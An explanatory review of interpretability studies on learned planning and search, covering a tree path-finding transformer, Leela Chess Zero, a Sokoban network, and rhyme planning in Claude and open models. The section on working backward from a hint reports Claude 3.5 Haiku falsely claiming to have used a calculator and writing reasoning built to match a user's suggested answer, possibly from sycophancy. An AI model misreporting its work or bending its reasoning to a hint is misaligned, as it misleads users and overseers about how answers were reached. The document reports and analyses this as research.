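In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths in trees. A tree is a set of nodes that branch out from a root, where every other node has exactly one parent. The network receives the connections in shuffled order, along with a goal node, and has to produce the path to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it was right on 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. The training trees are a small fraction of all possible trees, so memorization can't explain the score.

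Brinkmann and colleagues worked out the algorithm from correlational and causal evidence. The network first gathers the two ends of each connection at one token position. It then works back from the goal towards the root, looking up one parent at a time. This is backward chaining, an old technique in symbolic AI. If the path is too long for the number of layers, the network runs several chains in parallel from different nodes, and if that still isn't enough, it makes an informed guess.

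*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even one layer can be enough for this kind of problem if the network works through it over many output steps.

The network finds the path by working backwards from the goal, which involves no choices because each node in a tree has only one parent. A network that started from the root would have to pick a branch at every fork. This network does have a goal and a repeated procedure that it can use for new goals, but it needs no rival candidates and no way to score them. A language model that solves a problem people would solve by search may likewise have found a way to avoid searching.

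### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move. Without the search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Its developers trained it to reproduce the results of tree searches that an earlier version ran, so any internal approximation to search would have helped it in training.

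Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what the network computes at a given square. Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of future moves in these computations. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of the network didn't, reasoning that simple pattern recognition would fail on these. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

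For the patching test, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece. They chose changes that had a large effect on Leela's choice but little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing the activations of one square, at one layer, with those from the changed position. At layer 10, replacing the activations of the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the landing square of the first move, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

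Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which information about the third move reaches the first. In one attention head in layer 12, the landing square of the first move often attends to the landing square of the third. Setting that attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads have attention patterns that look like the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. These heads occur throughout the 15 layers, which fits what NicholasKees and janus expected, that a transformer would need several copies of any routine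 it has to use repeatedly.

A probe identified the landing square of the third move from Leela's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The score is high partly because the selected puzzles each have a single best line and Leela had solved them all. In 83% of them, the first two moves also land on the same square, typically because a player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The results were weaker on the rest. This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some sharp tactical positions, but much weaker evidence about how it plays in general.

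A search compares different lines of play, so looking ahead along one line is not enough. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares lines. To show that it does, researchers would have to find a score for each line and get Leela to switch moves by altering the scores.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), a later paper, found that Leela processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead depends heavily on the position. The paper also reports evidence that Leela considers several sequences of moves. This suggests that the network represents more than one candidate, but doesn't show that it scores them.

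*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails or works normally and is then overridden. Its subtitle gives the conclusion that learned priors override look-ahead. If so, Leela can compute the right continuation and still rate another move higher, presumably because that move resembles what is usually good. A search whose result is only one of several influences on the move would be weaker than the optimizer in the 2019 definition, in which the score determines the choice.

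On the five questions, there is clear evidence that Leela follows consequences several steps ahead and some evidence that it represents multiple candidates. The evidence doesn't establish an internal target, a scoring step or the ability to play for a different goal.

### Planning in Sokoban

The most complete account of learned planning concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes every box on a grid onto a target square. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push against a wall can make a level unsolvable.

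The network, DRC(3,3), is recurrent. It applies the same three layers three times for every move and keeps a memory between applications. This memory is a stack of grids, called channels, that line up with the squares of the board. The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards good play without providing a simulator of the game to plan with. Researchers had known since 2019 that networks of this design solve more levels if they get extra time before the first move, which suggests planning but doesn't show what happens inside the network.

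Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained a probe to read, for each square, the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if at all. The probe's readings, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. A similar probe read the player's own future path.

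The routes grew over successive rounds of computation, several at once, extending forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. This resembles a known method called bidirectional search. In some levels the network first formed an obvious but blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one that worked, or reassigned boxes to different targets. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign of evaluation, one of their three requirements. They present this evidence as qualitative, and it is weaker than their evidence for the other two.

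To test whether the network acts on its plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They then used the directions the probes had learned to edit the network's memory, marking the short route as unused and pointing the first step along the long one. When they edited the player's path, the network completed the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. When they edited a box's path, it did so in 56% to 81%. For edits of similar size in random directions, the average success rate was at most 34%.

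Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied the same design on harder levels. Their network had 1.29 million parameters, and a probe could predict over 90% of its box moves 50 steps in advance. Six extra steps of computation before the first move raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, with the largest gains on levels that have long solutions. The network solved some levels only with these extra steps. Without them, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early on those levels, often blocking the way for the other boxes. During the extra steps, the plan in its memory became longer and closer to what the network eventually did.

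The network also learned to create this thinking time itself. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plan improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments outside them. Adding six forced thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these often stood still instead of circling.

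Even so, their paper concludes, with low confidence, that the network does not search. It defines search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. The researchers saw plans change over time but could not find two complete plans represented at once, or a representation of how good each plan was. The thinking time a level required also did not correlate with how much work the level takes A*, a standard search algorithm. Their evidence was also compatible with a network that keeps improving a single plan using heuristics.

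*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then examined the weights. Its findings make the earlier conclusion look too cautious, because the network has in effect learned how a move changes a box's position. Many channels directly represent movement in one direction. If a box stands on a square where the "right" channel is strongly active, the network will push it right. Small sets of weights, which apply in the same way at every square, extend these activations one square at a time. One set activates the "right" channel at the next square to the right when it is active at the current square, and others handle turns.

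The same weights that grow plans also revise them. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. When a growing route runs into one, this activity spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps, so another route can develop. If two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

The experiments support this reading. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored memory of the 59 channels they had identified as carrying the plan, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased random sets of 37 plan channels, which reduced it by 41.3%. After they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a level of 40 by 40 squares, though it had trained on 10-by-10 levels. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks they trained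 separately.

The two papers from this group disagree partly about what counts as a candidate. The 2024 study looked for whole plans, each with a value attached. The later one found competition among pieces of plans, much as Wentworth suggested that a search might work over parts of solutions. If those pieces count as candidates, the Sokoban network has candidates and a procedure that repeats many times per level. Its memory also holds the locations of the targets, which serve as starting points for routes.

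The evidence so far does not show that the network scores routes by how well they help solve the whole puzzle. The strength of a route's activity decides whether the route survives, and obstacles lower that strength, so the network does check whether a route is possible. But some of the strength comes from fixed preferences. For instance, the weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, whatever the level looks like. The machinery works on new layouts, larger boards and additional boxes, but its goal in all of these tests was the one it had in training. Someone who wanted to redirect it, as Wentworth proposed, would know how to move a target, but it is less clear how to give the network another kind of goal.

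With those reservations, of the networks discussed here, this one comes closest to an internal search. Because it is recurrent, it is also not subject to the limit on sequential steps in a language model's forward pass.

### Why these networks were easier to read

In each case the researchers had a good idea of what they were looking for. Von Oswald and colleagues could write down the algorithm and compare it with the trained weights. Jenner and colleagues knew the best line in every puzzle and could guess that information about a move would be stored at its squares. The channels in the Sokoban network line up with the squares of the board, and Taufeeque and colleagues could assign a role to 75 of the 96 by looking at them. SAEs exist because researchers can't interpret the neurons of large language models this way. A plan for a paragraph doesn't correspond to positions on a board, and nobody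 knows in advance what its parts should be.

These networks would therefore be a good test of the newer tools. Someone could train transcoders on one of them, build attribution graphs, and check whether the graphs recover the algorithm that other methods have already found. Nobody seems to have published such a test on these networks, and the follow-up studies of Leela build on the approach of Jenner and colleagues.

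An ordinary attribution graph, which freezes attention, would probably do badly at showing this kind of computation. In the regression example, it would take the attention scores 3 and 6 as given and show the two example answers, 2 and 4, contributing to the prediction in fixed proportions, which looks like a weighted vote. The graph would omit the comparison of inputs that makes this vote a step of gradient descent. The same problem would arise with Leela, where much of what Jenner and colleagues found takes place in attention.

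## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence of planning in a production language model comes from a rhyming couplet about a rabbit. Lindsey and colleagues reported it in the March 2025 study that also contained the Dallas example, where they applied the 30-million-feature CLT to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku dates from October 2024 and is far behind the frontier today. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the couplet on the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 with a different tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and their attempts to change the planned rhyme worked about half the time. The original experiments traced the mechanism in more detail.

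The prompt was "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one token at a time could improvise such a line, getting as far as "starving" before choosing an ending that fits the sentence and rhymes with "grab it". Or it could choose the ending first and write a line that leads there. The researchers expected improvisation and, according to a summary by Anthropic, had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

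Haiku does seem to improvise in some cases, and the same method doesn't find a planned word every time a model produces one. Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model a puzzle in which the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" spell BOMB. It usually wrote the word correctly, but they found no representation of the whole word beforehand. Separate pathways each promoted part of the answer, and their results combined only in the output probabilities. The model had a roughly 10% chance of writing something like "BOMBO" instead.

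### From the rhyme sound to the planned word

The researchers built the couplet's attribution graph backward from the final word, "rabbit". An important group of features was active on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. If the model had improvised, it should have combined rhyme and meaning only at the end of the second line.

The path starts at "it", the last word of the first line. Features there activate features for rhyming with "eet", "it" and "et", which activate features for particular words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These word features are active on the newline. Just before the last word of the second line, the "rabbit" features activate "say rabbit" features, which raise the probability of "rabbit". Other features in the graph promote words that share an earlier sound with "grab it", such as the "ab" in "grab".

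Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, observe that features like the "rabbit" feature appear simply to represent the word, whether or not the model is planning to write it. A feature for "green" that Lindsey and colleagues used in their tests fires on that word in many contexts, including misspellings. Whether an active "rabbit" feature is a plan depends on when it is active and what it causes. The text hadn't mentioned a rabbit, so the feature wasn't a record of something the model had just read. It could still have been an association with carrots that had no effect on what the model wrote, and only interventions could rule that out.

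### Changing the planned word

Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention, which left them less room to fit the interpretation to the results. They then suppressed planned words and rhyme sounds at the newline, or injected different ones, and measured how the probability of the last word changed. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end on "habit". Injecting "green" could make it end on that word, even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that suppressing the rhyme feature produced "jaguar", which fits the description of a starving animal but doesn't rhyme either.

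Researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature at each token in turn, and the last word changed only when they did this at the newline. They did this to test whether injecting "green" simply makes a model more likely to say "green", wherever it is injected. If the injection had pushed the word straight into the output, it should have worked best near the end of the line.

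*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) raises the concern that, in studies that only read information from activations, attention heads may gather rhyme information at the newline without any later computation using it. The result also answers this concern, because later computation in this couplet clearly did use the information. Not every model works this way, since all but one of the open models that Ma and Rui tested relied on the rhyming word itself.

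Researchers distinguish two kinds of planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words before the planned word. A model could plan forward without planning backward. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", but it doesn't need that representation to produce "is", so this is unlikely to be backward planning.

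To look for backward planning in the couplet, Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features appeared in it and promoted features for comparisons, which are normally active just before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the wording changed to suit the other candidate, "habit". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) gives the altered line as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison because hunger can literally be a habit.

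The researchers also had the model rewrite the whole second line under each intervention, and took 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often it chose each ending. The model changed the structure of the line to reach the new last word.

They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light," which the model normally followed with a line about the peaceful night. With "green" injected, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit", the moon lit "the path of a lone white rabbit". Some results were more strained, such as a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green". One line presented as a success ends in "hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal as well as the word.

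The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers have planted, not how often it forms one by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the CLT may have missed these features in the other poems, or that the model may not always plan.

The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The injections show that the model can usually use a planned word if one is present at the newline, but not that it usually puts one there. If the CLT is missing features, planning is more common than the graphs suggest. Otherwise, Haiku often writes rhyming verse without planning, even though planning is obviously useful there.

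Maar and colleagues object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a single closed model, and that outsiders can't reproduce them. This is a good reason not to generalize from the couplet, but a weaker reason to doubt the explanation of the couplet itself, because the graphs and several kinds of intervention support it.

### Working backward from a hint

The study's other example of working backward is a piece of arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem in which it had to find cos(23423) and multiply the result by 5. Haiku can't calculate such a cosine, at least not directly. In one version of the test it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another version, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku then wrote out reasoning in which the cosine came to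 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. (In radians, the cosine is actually about 0.755.)

The graph traced the 0.8 back to features for the 4 in the hint and the 5 in the problem. These led through "divide by 5" features to a group labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8", and then to features that promote the digit 8. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the hint, the written reasoning consistently arrived at the new number. They also tried different hints on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Haiku could work out. Haiku always reached the correct answer to that problem, despite some second-guessing.

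This is good evidence that the target determined an intermediate step and that changing the target changed the step. It is poor evidence of search, because getting from 4 to 0.8 takes a single division and the researchers report no other candidate values. The small network that found paths through trees also worked backward, and each node had only one parent to move to.

The graph also doesn't show why Haiku used the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for sycophancy or for using hints may be involved, but their method can't trace why attention heads attended to the hint.

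### The claim about goals

Lindsey and colleagues generalize from the two cases, writing that models "think ahead" about goal states and also use representations of those goals "internally to select for goal-maximizing behavior". Taken literally, this comes close to the 2019 definition of an internal optimizer, but the experiments support a weaker claim.

Maximizing requires a quantity that can be higher or lower, but a line either ends on "rabbit" or doesn't, and the target in the cosine problem is a single number, 4. Selecting requires alternatives, and there is no sign of any in the cosine problem. Whether there are any in the couplet depends on whether we mean the choice of the last word or the choice of the words leading up to it.

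Writing the line involves choosing its last word and choosing the words that lead to it. For the last word, the target is something that rhymes with "grab it" and makes sense, and the candidates include "rabbit" and "habit". For the rest of the line, the target is "rabbit" itself, and rival candidates would be other wordings that end in it, such as a line in which a rabbit steals the carrot. Lindsey and colleagues don't describe any features for rival wordings. They describe "rabbit" activating features for comparisons, much as "Dallas" activated features for Texas. If we take the target from one choice and the candidates from the other, the couplet looks more like a search than it should.

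The choice of the last word is therefore the better place to look for an internal optimizer. It passes the first of the five questions, about a target, because suppressing or replacing the rhyme features changed the probabilities of the last word. It also passes the second, which a thermostat fails, because at least two candidates were active at once. The third question is whether the model scores the candidates against the target.

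### Scores or competing associations

A participant in the forum thread *Anthropic Microscope* suggests a simpler reading, in which removing "rabbit" just lets other rhymes such as "habit" move up. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the rhyme sound adds 2 to the activity of every word that rhymes with "grab it", and the carrot adds 1 to "rabbit". Then "rabbit" is at 3, "habit" at 2 and "green" at 0. The model writes the word with the highest activity, so it writes "rabbit", or "habit" if "rabbit" is removed.

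These associations are enough to reproduce the main results. If researchers remove "rabbit", "habit" is the strongest word left. If they set "green" to 5, the line ends on "green". If they remove the rhyme sound, the strength of "rabbit" falls to 1, and the name of another hungry animal can be stronger. Explaining the word "like" takes only one more association, between rabbits and comparisons, which the model could have learned from ordinary text. Nothing in this example generates an option and then evaluates it.

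In the example, the same connections that bring up "rabbit" and "habit" also rank them. A chess engine generates moves from the rules of the game, good and bad alike, and then applies a separate evaluation to the positions they lead to. A defender of the stronger claim could reasonably reply that 3 and 2 are scores, because they measure how well each word meets the two requirements and the higher score determines the choice. Evaluation functions in chess engines can also be sums of learned weights. The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions. But if the example counts as search, so does the Dallas prompt, and so would almost any case of recalling a fact from two clues.

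In most of the 25 poems, the model kept the injected word and wrote a line to suit it, which counts somewhat against a separate evaluation. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", and the model could still use the first line. If it had checked its planned word against the rhyme, it should have dropped "green" and gone back to a word that fitted. This isn't decisive, because a strong injection could overwhelm a check that works under normal conditions. The model might also check its candidates in earlier layers, before the researchers' intervention.

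The study describes a feature that becomes active in a late layer just before the word "rabbit". It makes the complete token "rabbit" less likely but the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar feature for "Austin" and often see others like it. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence in its output, though they are uncertain about the exact role. If the feature opposes whichever word is likeliest, it doesn't compare that word with a target, so it isn't evidence that the model is criticizing its own plan.

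Better evidence of scoring would be an experiment in which researchers lowered a separate feature for how well "rabbit" fits, left "rabbit" itself active, and saw the model switch to "habit". Lindsey and colleagues don't report such a test. Their graphs could also have missed a comparison made in attention, for instance in the heads that retrieve the planned word at the end of the line.

The fourth question is whether the process repeats or follows consequences several steps ahead. The model does look ahead, since it prepares for a word several tokens away. But it plans only a single word, and the reported path runs once from the rhyme sound to the candidates. The Sokoban network, by contrast, revises its routes over many rounds of computation. Haiku can read the plan again at each new token, but none of the experiments showed it re-evaluating it.

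Lindsey and colleagues list a related problem among their open questions. Haiku seems to hold alternative plans in parallel by activating a feature for each one. This can work for single words, which are common enough to have their own features, but not for every possible proof or computer program. A model planning something more complex would presumably have to combine features into candidates, and the researchers don't know how it would do this. Search would also be more useful for these complex plans, because a model can't recall an option it has never encountered.

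The couplet provides the strongest evidence on the fifth question, whether the same machinery works for a new target. Haiku wrote lines that led to "rabbit", "habit" and "green", and it could usually end a line on a word that nothing in the poem suggested. Someone could redirect the line, in the spirit of Wentworth's proposal, by changing a few features at one token. The experiments also changed which sound the last word should rhyme with, but they didn't test whether the same machinery could choose an ending by a criterion other than rhyme, such as which word is saddest or least expected.

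## Tests of rhyme planning in open models

The rabbit couplet came from a closed model that outsiders can't inspect. In 2026, several researchers looked for the same kind of planning in models whose weights anyone can download. Most of these models carry a rhyme from one line to the next, but few store it on the newline as Haiku does. The researchers disagree about whether the models choose earlier words to prepare for the rhyme.

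### Why decoding a later word is not enough

Much earlier work on planning in language models relied on probes. If a probe could read a later word from a model's activations, researchers often concluded that the model had planned it. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this standard is too weak. A model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on needs no plan, yet a probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead.

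A stricter proposed definition of planning has two conditions. The same representation must produce both forward and backward planning, and the planned word must be at least two tokens ahead, which rules out ordinary next-token prediction. Both conditions are causal, so researchers have to intervene on the model to test them. Neither requires the model to consider rival candidates or score them, so a model could satisfy both without searching.

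### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test, the correct next word depends on the word after it. For example, a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", so it has to choose "an" over "a" before it has written the noun. They wrote 458 prompts of this kind and two similar sets. In the is/are set, a prompt such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" needs a verb that agrees with the number after it. In the el/la set, a Spanish description needs an article that matches the gender of the noun that follows, as in "el pulpo" (the octopus).

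The tests covered five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. All five were usually right when the answer was "a", the more common article, but the two smallest wrote "a" every time. Accuracy on "an" rose through the middle sizes, and only the 14-billion model exceeded 80%. The smaller models sometimes failed even after calculating the right answer. In the is/are task, for example, they could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

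Hanna and Ameisen built attribution graphs with per-layer transcoders to find the mechanism. In the 14-billion model's graph for the example above, the description activates features for "accountant". These activate features that promote the beginning of that word, "acc", which activate features for saying "a" or "an". The last group raises the probability of "an", so the representation of the noun helps cause the article before it.

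The researchers tested this explanation by suppressing and boosting the features for the planned noun. On prompts that a model had answered correctly, setting these features to zero made it less likely to write "an". On prompts it had got wrong, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so these seem to have an early version of the same mechanism. When those models fail on "an", they have far fewer planning features active than when they succeed. Neither intervention had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because a model can write the more common article by default. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't improve performance.

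The planning features in these experiments influence the output mostly through intermediate features, such as those for saying "an". Hanna and Ameisen found this by repeating the interventions while freezing all the other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, and boosting now did harm as often as it helped. They ran this check because the "accountant" feature's output vector could happen to point partly towards "an", in which case boosting the feature would raise the probability of "an" without any planning.

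A sceptic could also say that the model treats "an accountant" as a single two-token expression. Hanna and Ameisen reply that they also found planning in the is/are task, where "is 1" is a much less plausible stored expression. This is a fair reply, although the planning features in that task were more common when the answer was between 1 and 3. The el/la experiments were less successful. Their features represented the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender, so they were poorly suited to choosing a Spanish article.

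Maar and colleagues found similar behaviour in smaller models, using a simpler method. They used pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and changed a model's activations near the end of a question to favour one noun over the other. In all 23 models they tested, the choice of article shifted to suit the favoured noun. Their prompts included two worked examples, one with "a" and one with "an", while Hanna and Ameisen gave only one. This may partly explain why Maar and colleagues saw the ability at 1 billion weights, while Hanna and Ameisen saw it become reliable only at 14 billion.

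Maar and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, by asking how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. The answer began "Now there". When they steered the model towards the answer 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and then "1" in 58%. The verb alone didn't cause the wrong number, because the model never wrote "1" when they added "is" to the prompt without steering. The steering must therefore have changed something about the number itself. This was one of their best cases, and steering rarely changed the number on other questions.

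These experiments are good evidence that a model's representation of a later word can influence its choice of an earlier word. They don't suggest a search, because the model represents one noun or number and adjusts one word to fit it.

### Whether the line prepares for its rhyme

Couplets are a harder test because the planned word is further away. Hanna and Ameisen had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model generate 985 first lines on 43 topics, then asked the five smaller models to complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a correct rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

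The larger models' graphs look quite different from Haiku's. In one example, the first line ends in "stayed" and the model's second line ends in "laid". The model wrote the first half of its line with little sign of a plan. Features for being near the end of a line of poetry then became active and caused attention heads to retrieve features for the sound of "stayed" from the end of the first line. These sound features stayed active until the model wrote a word that rhymed. Because the model got the sound it needed when its line was nearly finished, it didn't need to choose the word in advance.

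To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added amplified features for a different rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models followed the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is reasonable given that they rhyme correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention.

To test for backward planning, the researchers took lines that each model had written with and without steering and removed the last word. They then had the model complete both versions while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for that rhyme earlier in the steered line, that line should have been easier to finish correctly, but the success rates were about the same. When the models finished the steered lines without further steering, they returned to the original rhyme almost 60% of the time, so the earlier words evidently allowed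 either ending.

In a few of the 14-billion-parameter model's graphs, however, a feature for a word became active shortly before the word appeared, such as a "say night" feature just before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated features like this while models continued simple stories, the larger models sometimes produced a whole suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". They suggest that the models use these features to plan a short phrase but not a whole line. The features appeared in a small minority of couplets, and the effect of activating them was sensitive to the strength of steering.

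Maar and colleagues draw a more positive conclusion from a different test. They took a model's second line, for example "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed its last word and the first line of the poem. The model then had to finish the second line with no indication that it came from a rhyming poem. All 23 models still chose a word in the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading towards that ending. When a line had been written under steering towards a new rhyme, the models completed it with that rhyme about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original one.

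The two tests measure different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to in the papers' summaries. Maar and colleagues' test can detect a slight bias towards a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the wording helps a model that is already being pushed towards the new rhyme, and that push could hide a slight bias. They also selected rhyme features with a rule that they say misses many of them.

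Above-chance scores in the more positive test are weaker evidence of planning than they seem, because the subject of the first line could also explain them. First lines that end in "night" or "light" probably tend to have different subjects from those that end in "king" or "ring". A second line that continues the subject could end in a related word even if the model had not planned a rhyme. The steering could also carry some of this meaning, because Maar and colleagues derived it from average differences between lines in different rhyme families.

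The studies agree more closely about short phrases near the end of the line. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, a second line begins "Soaring above" and normally continues "where true joy will sing". When they steered the model towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "bathed in golden light" instead. They traced several such choices in Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads, which read from the last word of the first line and the newline after it. Giving only these two heads the outputs they would have had under steering reproduced between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the choice of phrase. These heads usually mattered towards the end of the line, as did the lookup Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen.

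### Where the models keep the rhyme

The location of the rhyme information helps to distinguish planning from looking back. A model that improvises could attend to the last word of the first line whenever it has to produce a rhyme. The newline has no sound of its own, so a rhyme stored there is one the model has computed for later use.

Maar and colleagues compared the two positions by steering at each. They chose 10 rhyme families and generated 105 first lines for each. To steer from one family to another, they averaged a model's activations over 85 lines from each, took the difference, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it to the residual stream at one token and one layer. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, though less well in the models that were worst at rhyming. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

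Maar and colleagues count both results as evidence of forward planning. The result at the last word seems to be much weaker evidence, since changing a model's representation of "brick" into something more like "pain" is close to changing the word in the prompt. A model that only attends back to the first line would also respond to this change.

The models' SAE features differ in a way that fits the steering results. One feature in a public SAE for Gemma 2 9B fires on words that rhyme with "night". It also fires on the newline after a first line with that rhyme, but not on the newline after the second line, when the rhyme is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, fires on the rhyming words but not on the newline, and steering at the newline doesn't work in that model. To change the rhyme of one couplet, Maar and colleagues added the Gemma feature at the newline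 and subtracted a feature for words that rhyme with "deep". The "night" rhyme appeared in 832 of 1,000 completions.

The Gemma feature represents a sound, whereas Haiku's "rabbit" feature represented a word. Maar and colleagues had less success making the Gemma models end a line on a chosen word ("light" rather than "night", or the reverse) than on a chosen rhyme family, especially in Gemma 2 9B. This matters for the second of the five questions, about candidates, because a rhyme family is only a requirement on the last word. Finding it at the newline doesn't show that the model represents any particular words there.

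Ma and Rui compared what a probe can read at the newline with what the model uses. In 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights, they used probes to predict the last word of a couplet's second line from activations at various tokens. In ordinary text, similar probes predicting a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency. In couplets, the probes at the newline did far better, although the rhyming word was also about eight tokens away. The signal at the newline was clear in the largest model of each family.

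They then tested whether this information affected the rhyme. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and replaced a model's activations at one token with those from the other line. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when the activations were replaced at every layer.

| Model | Replacing the last word of the first line | Replacing the newline |
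|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could decode rhyme information at the newline in all four models, but only Gemma-3-27B made much use of it. This is the strongest reason in these studies not to treat decoding as evidence of planning, because a researcher using only probes would have concluded that all four models plan at the newline.

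In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the rhyme information as it moved from the last word of the line to the newline. Replacing the last word's activations at one layer worked well in early layers but stopped working around layer 30, where replacing the newline's activations began to work. They attributed this change to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they passed the other line's rhyme to the newline through only these heads, 57% of completions switched, compared with 63% when they replaced the newline's whole residual stream at the best layer. Using random sets of heads instead had no effect. The patching results come from only five pairs of lines, and success at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs.

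### A stress test on small models

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) followed the Claude experiment more closely and used CLTs. He tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, using four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. As in the original, he suppressed one rhyme and injected another at each token in turn.

One prompt was a four-line poem whose third line ended in "about" and whose fourth stopped at "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected one for "around". In Gemma 2 2B, this raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 48%, but only when he intervened on the final token of the prompt. Intervening at any of the newlines had no effect. Six of the seven combinations had their effect at the final token, and the other had it one token earlier. Only two had effects large enough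 to change what the model would write.

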